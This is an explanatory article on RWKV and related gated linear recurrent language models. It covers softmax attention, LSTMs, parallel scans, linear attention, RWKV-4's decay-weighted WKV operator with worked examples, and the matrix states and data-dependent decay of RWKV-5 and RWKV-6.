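# RWKV and other gated linear recurrent models: how a fixed-size state replaces softmax attention

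## How do transformers and recurrent networks use earlier text?

RWKV is a family of language models, programs that predict what comes next in a text. The name stands for Receptance Weighted Key Value, after four quantities in its formulas. In *RWKV*, Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) trained versions with up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that keeps a record of every earlier piece of text and uses all of it at each step. RWKV instead carries forward a set of numbers that stays the same size however long the text gets. It borrows from both the transformer and the older recurrent networks that the transformer displaced.

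These models read and write text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each position in that list is a channel, so a model with 512 channels has 512 numbers for each token. A layer takes in one vector per token and passes on a revised one; the 2023 RWKV models stack between 12 and 40 layers. A head is one of several copies of the same operation that run side by side within a layer, each on its own shorter vectors.

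Much of the computation in a layer processes each token separately, but part of the layer has to bring in information from earlier tokens. Transformers and recurrent networks differ in how they do this.

### Softmax attention and the key-value cache

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around an operation now known as softmax attention. A layer multiplies the vector x_t of the token at position t by three learned matrices, which gives a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The key is what later tokens can find this token by, the value is what they get back, and the query describes what would be useful at the current position. The layer then computes

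    score_i  = (q_t · k_i) / √d
    weight_i = exp(score_i) / (exp(score_1) + ... + exp(score_t))
    y_t      = weight_1 v_1 + ... + weight_t v_t

The dot product q_t · k_i multiplies the two vectors channel by channel and adds up the results, so it is large when query and key point the same way. The second line is the softmax, which makes every score positive and scales the scores to sum to one. If three earlier tokens score 4, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the output y_t is almost entirely the first token's value. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of channels in a key, keeps the scores of long vectors from growing so large that the softmax stops responding to small changes during training.

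Each head returns a single average, so Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads of 64 channels, which can collect different information from different positions. In a model that generates text, the sums run only up to position t, because a token must not use information from later tokens.

The keys and values of old tokens cannot go, since nobody knows in advance what query a later token will produce. They also never change once computed. A transformer therefore stores them all while it generates, and this store is the key-value cache. With 512 channels, each layer adds 1,024 numbers to the cache per token, which makes about 100 million numbers per layer after 100,000 tokens. Each new query has to visit every stored key, so the work per new token grows in step with the text. (Without a cache it would be worse, because the model would redo the attention of all earlier positions at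 every step.)

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a layer can compute the outputs for all positions at once with a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very well. But the layer must still compare every token with every earlier token. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons and a text of 2,000 tokens about two million, so doubling the length quadruples the work. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) still name this quadratic growth in computation and the growing cache as the main limits on scaling dense attention. They add that a longer window does not by itself make a model use distant evidence reliably, since more stored candidates also mean more interference.

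The quadratic growth in attention's computation was not a serious problem in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations for n tokens and d channels, while a recurrent layer takes n·d². Attention therefore takes fewer operations when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have channels, which was usually true of sentences in machine translation. For documents of tens of thousands of tokens, the recurrent layer takes fewer.

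### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network keeps no record of individual tokens. It has a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it carries from one token to the next, and it updates the state each time it reads a token:

    h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)

Here W, U and b are learned, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The model discards x_t after this step, so anything the network will later use from the text so far must be stored in h_t. The state is, in a phrase from *Mamba-3* (2026), "a compressed summary of past inputs".

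This simple version is hard to train on long texts. Training sends error signals backwards through every step, and after many multiplications by U the signals tend either to fade to nothing or to blow up. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, was the standard remedy. Its state has two parts, a cell c_t and an output vector h_t, and it controls the cell with gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other vectors channel by channel (written ⊙):

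    f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)       forget gate
    i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)       input gate
    o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)       output gate
    n_t = tanh(W_n x_t + U_n h_{t-1} + b_n)    new content
    c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ n_t
    h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of each channel of the old cell is kept, the input gate sets how much new content is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell is passed to the rest of the network. If a channel holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the new content is −0.5, the channel becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67. Small differences in the forget gate have large effects over many tokens. After 100 tokens, about 37 per cent of a stored number remains if the gate stays at 0.99, and almost none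 remains if it stays at 0.9.

The 1997 version had no forget gate; Gers and colleagues added it later so that the network could reset itself. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 runs. They found that the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh in the last line) were the design's most critical components.

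### Why these gates force training to go token by token

The forget gate at position 500 depends on h_499, which depends on c_499, which depends on the gates at position 499, and so on back to the beginning. Having the whole text in advance does not help, because the gates depend on states that the network has yet to compute. A graphics processor with thousands of units can work on many texts at once, but within each text it must compute the steps one at a time.

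The cell's own update is not at fault. If the gates were available in advance, it would have the form

    s_t = a_t ⊙ s_{t-1} + b_t

with every a_t and b_t given. Two such steps in a row make

    s_{t+1} = (a_{t+1} ⊙ a_t) ⊙ s_{t-1} + (a_{t+1} ⊙ b_t + b_{t+1})

which is again a factor times the old state plus a constant. One processor can therefore condense tokens 501 to 1,000 into a single factor and a single constant before anyone knows the state at token 500, and another can join the pieces afterwards. This technique is the parallel scan. With enough processors, a text of 1,024 tokens takes about ten rounds of pairwise merging in place of 1,024 steps. Two steps of the tanh network do not merge in this way, since a tanh inside a tanh has no shorter form.

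Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, drew the practical conclusion and computed the gates from the current input alone:

    g_t = σ(U x_t + b)
    h_t = g_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 − g_t) ⊙ τ(V x_t + b')

where τ can be any non-linear function. Their parallel implementation of such recurrences ran up to about 40 times faster than a serial one on sequences of 65,536 steps. On sequences of 16 steps it was many times slower, because the merging has overheads of its own. They also used this layer to supply the gates of an LSTM with a stand-in for the previous output, and trained the result on a task where the answer depended on an item about a million steps back. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, later applied the same surgery directly to the LSTM and to its simpler cousin, the gated recurrent unit. They deleted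 h_{t-1} from the gates and the new content, and the stripped-down models trained in parallel and held their own against recent designs on a range of tasks.

Classical gates rule out the simple parallel scan, but there is now a workable way to use parallel scans indirectly. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treat all the states of a text as the unknowns of one large system of equations. They guess a solution, replace the equations with a linear approximation around the guess, solve that with a parallel scan, and repeat. Each round is itself a linear recurrence, and three rounds were enough for their adapted LSTMs and gated recurrent units. The method ran up to 665 times faster than stepping through the text, and they used it to train models of 7 billion parameters. It requires extra computation, and they had to redesign the networks so that the channels interact very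 little within a step, because the merging in the scan would otherwise take too much computation.

### Linear attention

Attention can also become a recurrence. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed how, and the core of the argument takes only a few lines. Stack the queries of a text of T tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise as K and V. Leave out the softmax. The outputs are then

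    Y = (Q Kᵀ) V = Q (Kᵀ V)

because the grouping of a matrix product does not affect the result. It does affect the size of what lies in between. For 10,000 tokens and a head of 64 channels, Q Kᵀ holds 100 million scores, one for each pair of tokens, while Kᵀ V holds 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and would hold 4,096 for a text of any length. The softmax prevents this regrouping, since it has to act on each individual score before the values come in.

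As written, the formula lets every token draw on the whole text, including what comes after it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, note that the mask which hides later tokens rules out the regrouping for all positions in one go. It still works for each position separately. The output at position t is the sum of (q_t · k_i) v_i over the tokens up to t, and q_t is a common factor that can come out of the sum:

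    S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ
    y_t = S_t q_t

The outer product v_t k_tᵀ is a table with a row for each value channel and a column for each key channel, where each entry is the product of the two corresponding numbers. S_t is the running sum of these tables. It contains the same numbers as Kᵀ V over the first t tokens, with rows and columns swapped, and it is a state in the same sense as the recurrent network's. The key-value cache of the same head would take 128 numbers per token, so it would be larger than this state after 32 tokens.

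The same trained parameters allow two ways of computing the same outputs. During generation, the model updates S and reads it once per token, and the computation per token does not depend on how much text came before. During training, it can process all positions in parallel, because a running sum is the simplest case of a parallel scan. In practice, storing a full matrix for every position requires moving a lot of data to and from memory, so Yang and colleagues split the text into chunks. Within a chunk, tokens are compared pair by pair, as in a transformer, and the state is passed from one chunk to the next. For a text of T tokens with d channels and chunks of C tokens, this takes on the order of T·C·d + T·d² operations, with no T² term.

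Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the softmax by passing queries and keys through a function that makes every channel positive, then dividing the result by a second running sum so that the weights still added up to one. Matching the softmax exactly would have required infinitely many channels. According to Yang and colleagues, later work found that the plain version above, with neither the function nor the division, does well in practice. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that, apart from the division, linear attention is equivalent to a scheme of Schmidhuber's from the early 1990s, in which one network writes outer products into the weights of another.

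The fixed-size state in plain linear attention has a limitation, because its update only adds and never removes old content. If a text reports that a door is open and later that it is shut, and both tokens produce the same key, a read returns the sum of the two values. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that old content only becomes a smaller share of a growing total. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on small language models of 340 million parameters, using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Training perplexity was 23.2 with plain linear attention, 16.6 when the old state was multiplied by a constant factor below one at each step, and 14.8 with a forget gate computed from the input.

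Values stored under overlapping keys also blur together, even when nothing in the text is out of date. For example, storing the value 10 under key (1, 0) and the value 20 under key (0.6, 0.8) gives the state 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16). Reading it with the first key gives 22 instead of 10, because the keys' dot product of 0.6 adds 0.6 × 20 = 12. This interference disappears only when the keys are at right angles to each other. As Schlag and colleagues point out, a space of d channels has at most d such directions, so a state with 64-channel keys can hold at most 64 associations without interference. Beyond that, some blending is unavoidable, whereas a transformer's cache would just get longer.

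Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, single out two prominent additions to the basic update. The forget gate fades the whole state. The delta rule removes part of what the state returns for a key before writing the new value there.

### What "gated" and "linear" mean

Both additions fit a single formula for the matrix state:

    S_t = S_{t-1} A_t + v_t k_tᵀ

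Plain linear attention does not change the old state before adding to it, so A_t is the identity matrix. With a forget gate, A_t is a diagonal matrix of numbers between 0 and 1. With the delta rule, A_t removes part of the old state in the direction of the key, and the write strength that controls how much is removed also scales the new value.

A gated linear recurrent model is linear in its old state. Each update multiplies S_{t-1} by one term and adds another, without passing S_{t-1} through a tanh or sigmoid. This linearity makes it possible to merge several steps into one. The model is gated because the multipliers vary with the text, but it computes them from the layer's input and not from the layer's state, so they are all available before the recurrence starts. An LSTM also has gates, but it computes them partly from its previous state, so they are not available in advance.

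The model as a whole is therefore still non-linear. The gates, keys and values can be non-linear functions of the input, and each layer applies further non-linear steps to its output before passing it on. A gate in the second layer can respond to earlier text because its input includes what the first layer read from its state. Martin and Cundy describe the non-linear depth of such a network as its number of layers, not the length of the sequence. An LSTM, by contrast, applies a non-linearity to its state at every token. Danieli and colleagues see the loss of this step as a real limit on what gated linear recurrent models can express, which their designers accepted to make parallel training possible.

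## How does RWKV-4 mix past tokens with decay and gating?

RWKV-4, which Peng and colleagues described in 2023, runs as a recurrent network, but its formulas come from attention. According to the RWKV project's history, founder Bo Peng began studying transformers in 2020 and found that they improved when a token's influence decayed with distance and when each token's vector was mixed with the previous one's. He later found that both changes also improved an Apple design that doesn't use dot products, and RWKV grew out of that design.

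### The Attention Free Transformer

Zhai, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *An Attention Free Transformer*, kept the weighted average of softmax attention but changed where the weights come from. In the Attention Free Transformer, or AFT, a token's score is its key plus a learned number for the pair of positions, in place of the dot product of key and query:

    y_t = σ(q_t) ⊙ [ Σ e^(w_{t,i} + k_i) ⊙ v_i ] / [ Σ e^(w_{t,i} + k_i) ]      (i from 1 to t)

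The layer computes each channel separately. Each channel of a key is a strength that sets how much the same channel of the value counts in the average. A position bias, w_{t,i}, adjusts the strength of token i when the model is at position t. The query passes through a sigmoid to gate the finished average and is not matched against the keys. Zhai and colleagues point out that this amounts to attention with one head per channel, since every channel has its own weights over the past.

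The table of position biases has about a million entries for a text of 1,024 tokens, although a model that cannot use later tokens needs only half of them. Zhai and colleagues shrank the table by writing it as the product of two narrow matrices. On a task of generating small images, this cut the parameters per layer from 9.6 million to 0.6 million and slightly improved the results. But the computation still grew with the square of the sequence length. Token 5 may have unrelated biases at positions 20 and 21, so the layer cannot reuse the sum from position 20 and has to compute a new one for position 21.

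Dropping the biases makes the computation linear but makes the predictions worse. Zhai and colleagues tested this on Enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, with models of 24 layers and 256 channels. A transformer scored 1.130 bits per character (lower is better), AFT with biases for nearby positions scored 1.154, and AFT with no biases scored 1.209.

### One decay rate per channel

Peng and colleagues replaced the whole table with a rule:

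    w_{t,i} = −(t − i) w

Here w is a vector with one non-negative number per channel. A token's weight in a channel shrinks by the same factor, e^(−w), at each later position. Moving from position 20 to 21 multiplies all the old weights in that channel by this factor, so one multiplication updates the old sum.

The full formula, which Peng and colleagues call the WKV operator after its weights, keys and values, treats the current token separately:

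    wkv_t = [ Σ e^(−(t−1−i)w + k_i) ⊙ v_i + e^(u + k_t) ⊙ v_t ]
            / [ Σ e^(−(t−1−i)w + k_i) + e^(u + k_t) ]                (i from 1 to t−1)

Going back from the present, the position factors are e^u, 1, e^(−w), e^(−2w) and so on, so decay starts two tokens back. The current token has its own learned parameter, the bonus u, which Peng and colleagues added to protect w from degrading. Without u, a channel would probably be at risk of degrading w because it might have to give up a good decay rate to give the current token the right weight. The name "bonus" is slightly misleading at the start of training, when e^u is between about 0.18 and 0.49, below the previous token's factor of 1.

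In *A Survey of RWKV*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2024) name the relative decay and the separate u as the two main differences from AFT. Together they need only two parameters per channel in each layer. The largest RWKV-4 model has 40 layers of 5,120 channels, so 204,800 of its 14 billion parameters are decay rates.

### The running numerator and denominator

Both sums over the past can run as recurrences. Call the numerator a and the denominator b, and start both at zero:

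    wkv_t = (a_{t−1} + e^(u + k_t) ⊙ v_t) / (b_{t−1} + e^(u + k_t))
    a_t   = e^(−w) ⊙ a_{t−1} + e^(k_t) ⊙ v_t
    b_t   = e^(−w) ⊙ b_{t−1} + e^(k_t)

The layer computes its output from the old a and b, then adds the new token to them. The bonus affects the output but is not added to the state.

Take a single channel with a decay factor of 0.5 and u = 0. Three tokens arrive with keys 0, ln 4 and 0, so that e^k is 1, 4 and 1, and with values 1, 3 and 5. The direct formula at token 3 gives token 1 a weight of 0.5 × 1, token 2 a weight of 4 and token 3 a weight of 1. The output is (0.5 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 5) / (0.5 + 4 + 1) = 17.5 / 5.5 = 3.18. The recurrence reaches the same number without looking back:

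| Token | e^k | Value | Output before the gate | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | (1 + 12) / (1 + 4) = 2.6 | 0.5 × 1 + 12 = 12.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 4 = 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | (12.5 + 5) / (4.5 + 1) = 3.18 | 0.5 × 12.5 + 5 = 11.25 | 0.5 × 4.5 + 1 = 3.25 |

Without decay, the output at token 3 would be (1 + 12 + 5) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 18 / 6 = 3.0. Decay raises the result slightly because it halves the weight of the oldest value, which is also the lowest.

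The division by b also keeps error signals from blowing up during training. Peng and colleagues show that the sensitivity of a WKV output to the value matrix W_v is a weighted average of the layer's inputs, so it cannot exceed the largest input, no matter how long the text is.

The exponentials can overflow. Wind (2023) notes in *How the RWKV language model works* that the largest number in the 16-bit format such models often use is 65,504, which e^k exceeds once k passes 11. The working code therefore stores a and b in scaled-down form, with the scale in a third vector. Two more vectors hold the previous inputs of the layer's two halves, so the state has five vectors per layer, or about a million numbers in total for the largest model. The key-value cache of a transformer of the same width would be larger after three tokens.

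Since a and b are linear recurrences, a parallel scan could compute them for a whole text at once. Peng and colleagues left that for future work and processed the tokens in order, even during training. This was practical because most of the layer's computation is in the matrix multiplications that produce the keys, values and gates, which do not depend on the state and run in parallel over all tokens. Wind, who wrote custom GPU code for the serial part, estimates that in a model with 1,024 channels it takes about a thousandth as much arithmetic as the multiplications. In the standard software, the serial part had still been slower than the multiplications.

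### Fast and slow channels

A channel's half-life, the number of tokens after which an old weight has halved, is ln 2 / w. It is one token for a decay factor of 0.5, between six and seven for 0.9, about 69 for 0.99, and about 693 for 0.999. A layer with thousands of channels can therefore hold the last few words in some channels and a blend of the last several pages in others.

The model learns these rates from unequal starting values. To keep w positive, the code learns a number x and sets w = e^x, so the decay factor is e^(−e^x), as given in a comment in the reference program *RWKV in 150 lines*. In each layer, Peng and colleagues start x at −5 in the first channel and raise it to 3 in the last channel, which gives half-lives from about 103 tokens down to a small fraction of a token. The values in between follow a different curve in each layer, so the middle channel starts with a half-life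 of less than one token in the first layer and about 14 tokens in the last layer.

Training keeps this pattern and makes it more pronounced. In their 169-million-parameter model, Peng and colleagues found many decay factors near zero in the first layer, which suits local operations such as parsing words. In the last layers, they found several at or very near one, which can preserve information through the whole text. They caution that the pattern comes partly from the starting values.

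A half-life measures how quickly a token loses weight relative to newer tokens. If the tokens after an important one all have very low keys, a and b shrink together and their ratio barely changes. A high key also keeps a token influential for longer. In the example, token 2's key of ln 4 quadruples its weight, which offsets two half-lives of decay. Two half-lives last only two tokens in this channel, but 138 tokens in a channel with a decay factor of 0.99.

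A strong key also nearly overwrites a channel. When token 2 arrives, the stored average a/b moves from 1 to 2.78, which is 89 per cent of the way to the new value of 3. The strong key also leaves a large denominator behind, so token 3, with its ordinary key, moves the average only 31 per cent of the way from 2.78 to 5. The model can therefore protect a value by writing it with a strong key, but when that value goes out of date, the model can only write something stronger or wait for the decay.

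An LSTM would use its forget gate here, but RWKV-4 has no such gate on its state, since its decay factor e^(−w) is the same for every text. Its state update is linear but not gated, and the gating is applied to the output. The RWKV code page, which Bo Peng maintains, describes a workaround in which the model moves information between channels. An ordinary recurrent network might change a channel's decay from 0.8 to 0.5 depending on the text, while RWKV moves the information from a channel with 0.8 to one with 0.5. This works if the model has spare channels with suitable decay rates and a later layer does the moving, since the original copy stays where it is. RWKV-6 was the first version to make the decay factor depend on the input, which *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) describes as a major innovation.

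Peng and colleagues also traced one fact through their 430-million-parameter model. They ran it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with the answer "Paris" and recorded every internal value. Then they ran it again with noise added to the tower's name and restored the recorded values one place at a time to see which ones made "Paris" likely again. The model had retrieved the location in layer 4, right after reading "The Eiffel". The information then passed to higher layers and was carried forward in the state, mostly in layer 20, until the token "of", where the answer was needed. This illustrates the mechanism, but a single prompt doesn't show how reliable it is.

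### Token shift and the receptance gate

The keys and values in all these formulas come from a blend of two tokens. RWKV-4 mixes the current input x_t with the previous one, channel by channel, and then multiplies by a learned matrix:

    k_t = W_k (μ_k ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_k) ⊙ x_{t−1})
    v_t = W_v (μ_v ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_v) ⊙ x_{t−1})
    r_t = W_r (μ_r ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_r) ⊙ x_{t−1})

Token shift mixes each channel of the current token's input with the same channel of the previous token's, using learned weights μ. These weights are usually between 0 and 1, and keys, values and receptance each have their own. With μ = 1 a channel uses only the current token, and with μ = 0 only the previous one. When the model reads "York" after "New", it can therefore store information about the American city without retrieving "New" from the state. At the start of training, the key's μ runs evenly from 0 to 1 across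 the channels in the first layer and is close to 1 for nearly all channels in the last layers, so early layers begin with the most mixing.

*State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) connects token shift with induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Token shift makes this possible within one layer by mixing the previous token into the key, so that each token is stored under the one before it. But the circuit also needs a query to look up the match, and RWKV-4 has none, so the benefit is clearer from RWKV-5 on, where the receptance becomes a query that reads a matrix state.

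In RWKV-4 the receptance r_t is a gate, in the place where AFT has its query:

    o_t = W_o (σ(r_t) ⊙ wkv_t)

In the worked example, r = 0 gives σ(r) = 0.5, so the output of 3.18 becomes 1.59. With r = 3 the gate would let through 95 per cent, or 3.03, and with r = −3 only 0.15. The gate can shrink a channel's content but cannot enlarge it or change its sign. The matrix W_o then combines the channels, and the layer adds the result to the token's vector. Bo Peng explains on his code page that the key, k, is the strength of the information a token passes to future tokens, and the receptance, r, determines whether the current token uses the information it receives.

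### What the current token cannot change

The formulas have a consequence that separates RWKV-4 from softmax attention. Take two past tokens i and j, with i the older. In a given channel, the ratio of their weights is

    weight_i / weight_j = e^(k_i − k_j − (j − i)w)

This ratio depends on the two keys and the distance between the tokens, but not on t or anything computed from the token at t. In the example, token 1 has one eighth of the weight of token 2 when the model reads token 3 (0.5 against 4), token 4 (0.25 against 2), and the rest of the text. In softmax attention the same ratio is exp(q_t · (k_i − k_j) / √d), so a new query can reverse it.

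The current token does have some influence on the result. Writing the stored average as m = a/b, the output before the gate is

    wkv_t = λ_t ⊙ m_{t−1} + (1 − λ_t) ⊙ v_t,   where λ_t = b_{t−1} / (b_{t−1} + e^(u + k_t))

At token 3 the stored average is 2.78 and its weight λ is 0.82. A larger key at token 3 would lower λ, and the gate then scales the mixed result. Both act on the channel's past as a whole, so neither can change the weight of token 1 relative to token 2.

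Suppose a text gives Anna's flight time and then Ben's. In a transformer, a question about Anna and a question about Ben produce different queries, which pick out different tokens. In RWKV-4, any channel that took in both times holds a fixed blend of them, and both questions retrieve that blend, only scaled differently. The model can still tell the times apart if it stored them in different channels, because the gate can open some channels and close others. But it has to sort the times into channels as it reads them, before it knows the question. In AFT, position biases let the ratio between the weights on two past tokens vary with the current position t, but the content of the token at t already had no effect on that ratio.

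How much this matters depends on how well thousands of channels and dozens of layers can make up for it, which can't be determined from the formula alone. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, rewrite the layer as a table of attention weights for each channel, with a row for each reading position, so that researchers can inspect RWKV with tools made for transformers. The gate multiplies a whole row of the table at a time. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, group RWKV-4 with models that have fixed transitions, meaning their state changes by the same rule at every step. RWKV-4 belongs there because its fixed decay turns a and b into convolutions, which are sums with a fixed pattern of weights that slides along the text. They tested how well models could infer an unfamiliar artificial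 language from example strings. Transformers did clearly better than recurrent models, and models with fixed transitions did worst.

### Channel-mixing

The other half of an RWKV-4 layer, channel-mixing, takes the place of the transformer's feed-forward network. It has its own token shift, which gives a second receptance r' and key k', and then computes

    o'_t = σ(r'_t) ⊙ (W'_v max(k'_t, 0)²)

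The function max(k, 0)² is the squared ReLU, which Bo Peng took from an earlier transformer variant, Primer. It turns negative numbers into zero and squares the rest, so −1, 0.5 and 2 become 0, 0.25 and 4. The key is four times as wide as the token's vector, and W'_v brings it back to the original width. Despite its name, this key does not weight past tokens. The only earlier information that channel-mixing itself adds is the previous token's vector, through the shift.

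Channel-mixing holds most of the parameters. For D channels, its matrices have 9D² numbers in total, compared with 4D² for the four matrices of time-mixing. Normalisation before each half rescales the vector to a standard range, and each half adds its output to the vector it received. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

### Training and results in 2023

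Peng and colleagues trained six models, from 169 million to 14 billion parameters, on one pass through the Pile, a public text collection of about 330 billion tokens, using texts 1,024 tokens long. They compared the models with transformers of similar size and training from three families, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, on twelve benchmarks that included science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. On average, RWKV-4 performed about as well as these transformers. To keep the comparison fair, they left out transformers such as LLaMA, which had trained on far more text for their size. The result was evidence that a recurrent network could match a transformer at equal training effort, but it did not show that RWKV-4 was among the strongest models of its day.

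Other tests were more mixed. On Enwik8, a 12-layer RWKV reached 1.178 bits per character, about the same as the 1.180 of an AFT model of that size with local biases, while the transformer reached 1.137. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, RWKV averaged 72 per cent, against 54 for a standard transformer and 86 for S4, a recurrent model from another family. It came close to S4 on text but was far behind on images. Because the decay rule applies at any distance, Peng and colleagues could train the models further on longer texts after the main training. They doubled the training length in steps up to 8,192 tokens, and the error on held-out text fell as the context grew.

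Some recent work still uses the formula. *HFRWKV* (2026) presents a hardware accelerator built around the WKV average. *Synergizing Global Pattern Learning and Time Order Characterization in Mobile Channel Prediction* (2026) applies the average to forecasting radio conditions, where a built-in decay makes sense because old measurements become less relevant.

Peng and colleagues expected the model to do worse on tasks that need small details from far back in a text, which they attributed to "the funneling of information through a single vector representation over many time steps". They also found it more sensitive than transformers to the order of a prompt. Their proposed remedies included better decay formulas and a larger state.

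## What did RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 change?

The 2023 RWKV-4 paper proposed a larger state and better decay formulas to help the model forget less. Later versions added both within two years. RWKV-5 (Eagle) keeps a matrix in each head and uses the receptance to query it. RWKV-6 (Finch) makes the matrix's decay rate depend on the text. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues presented both versions in *Eagle and Finch* (2024). RWKV-7 (Goose) followed in 2025 with an update that can replace one stored item while leaving the others nearly unchanged.

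### RWKV-5: a matrix state and a query

RWKV-5 takes the matrix state of linear attention and adds decay to it. Each layer splits its channels into heads of 64, and each head keeps a table of 64 × 64 numbers:

    S_t = S_{t−1} diag(w) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here diag(w) is a table with the decay factors w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it shrinks column j of the old state by the factor w_j. Keys index the columns, so every key channel has its own decay factor, which is still the same for every text. (The 2024 paper swaps rows and columns, which makes no difference to the result.)

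RWKV-5 removes the exponential that RWKV-4 applied to keys, so keys can be negative. It also removes the running denominator that turned the sum into an average, and instead normalises each head's output. According to the RWKV-7 paper by Peng and colleagues, the denominator had a similar effect but needed more computation and memory and was harder to code.

The reading step is

    y_t = (S_{t−1} + v_t (u ⊙ k_t)ᵀ) r_t
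    o_t = W_o (SiLU(g_t) ⊙ LayerNorm(y_t))

where u is the learned bonus for the current token, as in RWKV-4, and LayerNorm is the normalisation, which works on each head separately. RWKV-5 drops the sigmoid that made the receptance a gate and multiplies the state by r_t, so the receptance now works like the query of linear attention. A past token i contributes

    ( r_t · (w^(t−1−i) ⊙ k_i) ) v_i

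to the head's output. The bracket is a single number, the match between the current receptance and the faded key. Because it contains r_t, the relative weight of two past tokens changes with the current token, which the RWKV-4 formula ruled out. If a head stores Anna's flight time under one key and Ben's under a very different one, a question about Anna can produce a receptance that returns mostly her time.

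Because channels can decay at different rates, the receptance also has some control over how much weight older tokens get. Suppose a key is (1, 1) and its two channels have decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Three tokens later, the key has decayed to (0.81, 0.25). A receptance of (1, 0) gives this token a score of 0.81, and a receptance of (0, 1) gives it 0.25. Older tokens therefore get more weight when the receptance has larger values in the slowly decaying channels.

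A new vector g_t, with its own token shift and its own matrix, now does the gating that the receptance used to do. The gate is SiLU(g), which is g multiplied by σ(g). SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and dips to about −0.28 for moderately negative ones, so the new gate, unlike the old one, can amplify a channel or flip its sign. To keep the number of parameters about the same despite the extra matrix, Peng and colleagues narrowed the hidden layer of channel-mixing from 4 to 3.5 times the model's width.

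The state grows from 5 numbers per channel in each layer to 66, with 64 for the matrices and 2 for the token shifts. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 channels, this is about 8.7 million numbers instead of 0.66 million. The decay also starts slower than in RWKV-4, with initial half-lives ranging from just under 2 to about 280 tokens.

### RWKV-6: decay that depends on the text

RWKV-6 leaves this structure alone and replaces the fixed w with a w_t that the layer computes afresh for each token:

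    S_t = S_{t−1} diag(w_t) + v_t k_tᵀ
    w_t = exp(−exp(d_t))
    d_t = λ + B tanh(A x̃_t)

The vector x̃_t is the token-shifted input, λ is a learned starting point for each channel that corresponds to RWKV-5's fixed rate, and the last term is an offset that depends on the text. A column loses less than 1 per cent of its content at a token when d is −5, and 93 per cent when d is 1. A token that ends a topic can therefore clear some columns in one step, which the fixed decay of RWKV-4 and RWKV-5 did not allow.

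The matrices A and B form a low-rank network, which has a narrow middle layer. In the 3-billion-parameter Finch, which has 2,560 channels, A maps the channels down to 64 numbers and B maps those back up. Together, A and B have about 330,000 parameters, compared with 6.6 million for a full matrix. All the low-rank networks together add little more than 1 per cent to the model's size.

Token shift becomes dependent on the text in the same way. In place of fixed learned proportions, RWKV-6 uses

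    m_t  = λ' + B' tanh(A' (x_t + μ ⊙ (x_{t−1} − x_t)))
    x̃_t = x_t + m_t ⊙ (x_{t−1} − x_t)

where m_t is the previous token's share in each channel. The layer makes a provisional mix with a fixed μ, computes the real proportions from it, and mixes again. Receptance, key, value, gate and decay each have their own λ', A' and B'. Peng and colleagues suggest that important tokens can in this way mark themselves for inclusion and unimportant ones can stay out of the state, though they offer this as intuition.

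With RWKV-6 the family becomes gated as well as linear in its state, since w_t depends on the layer's input but never on S.

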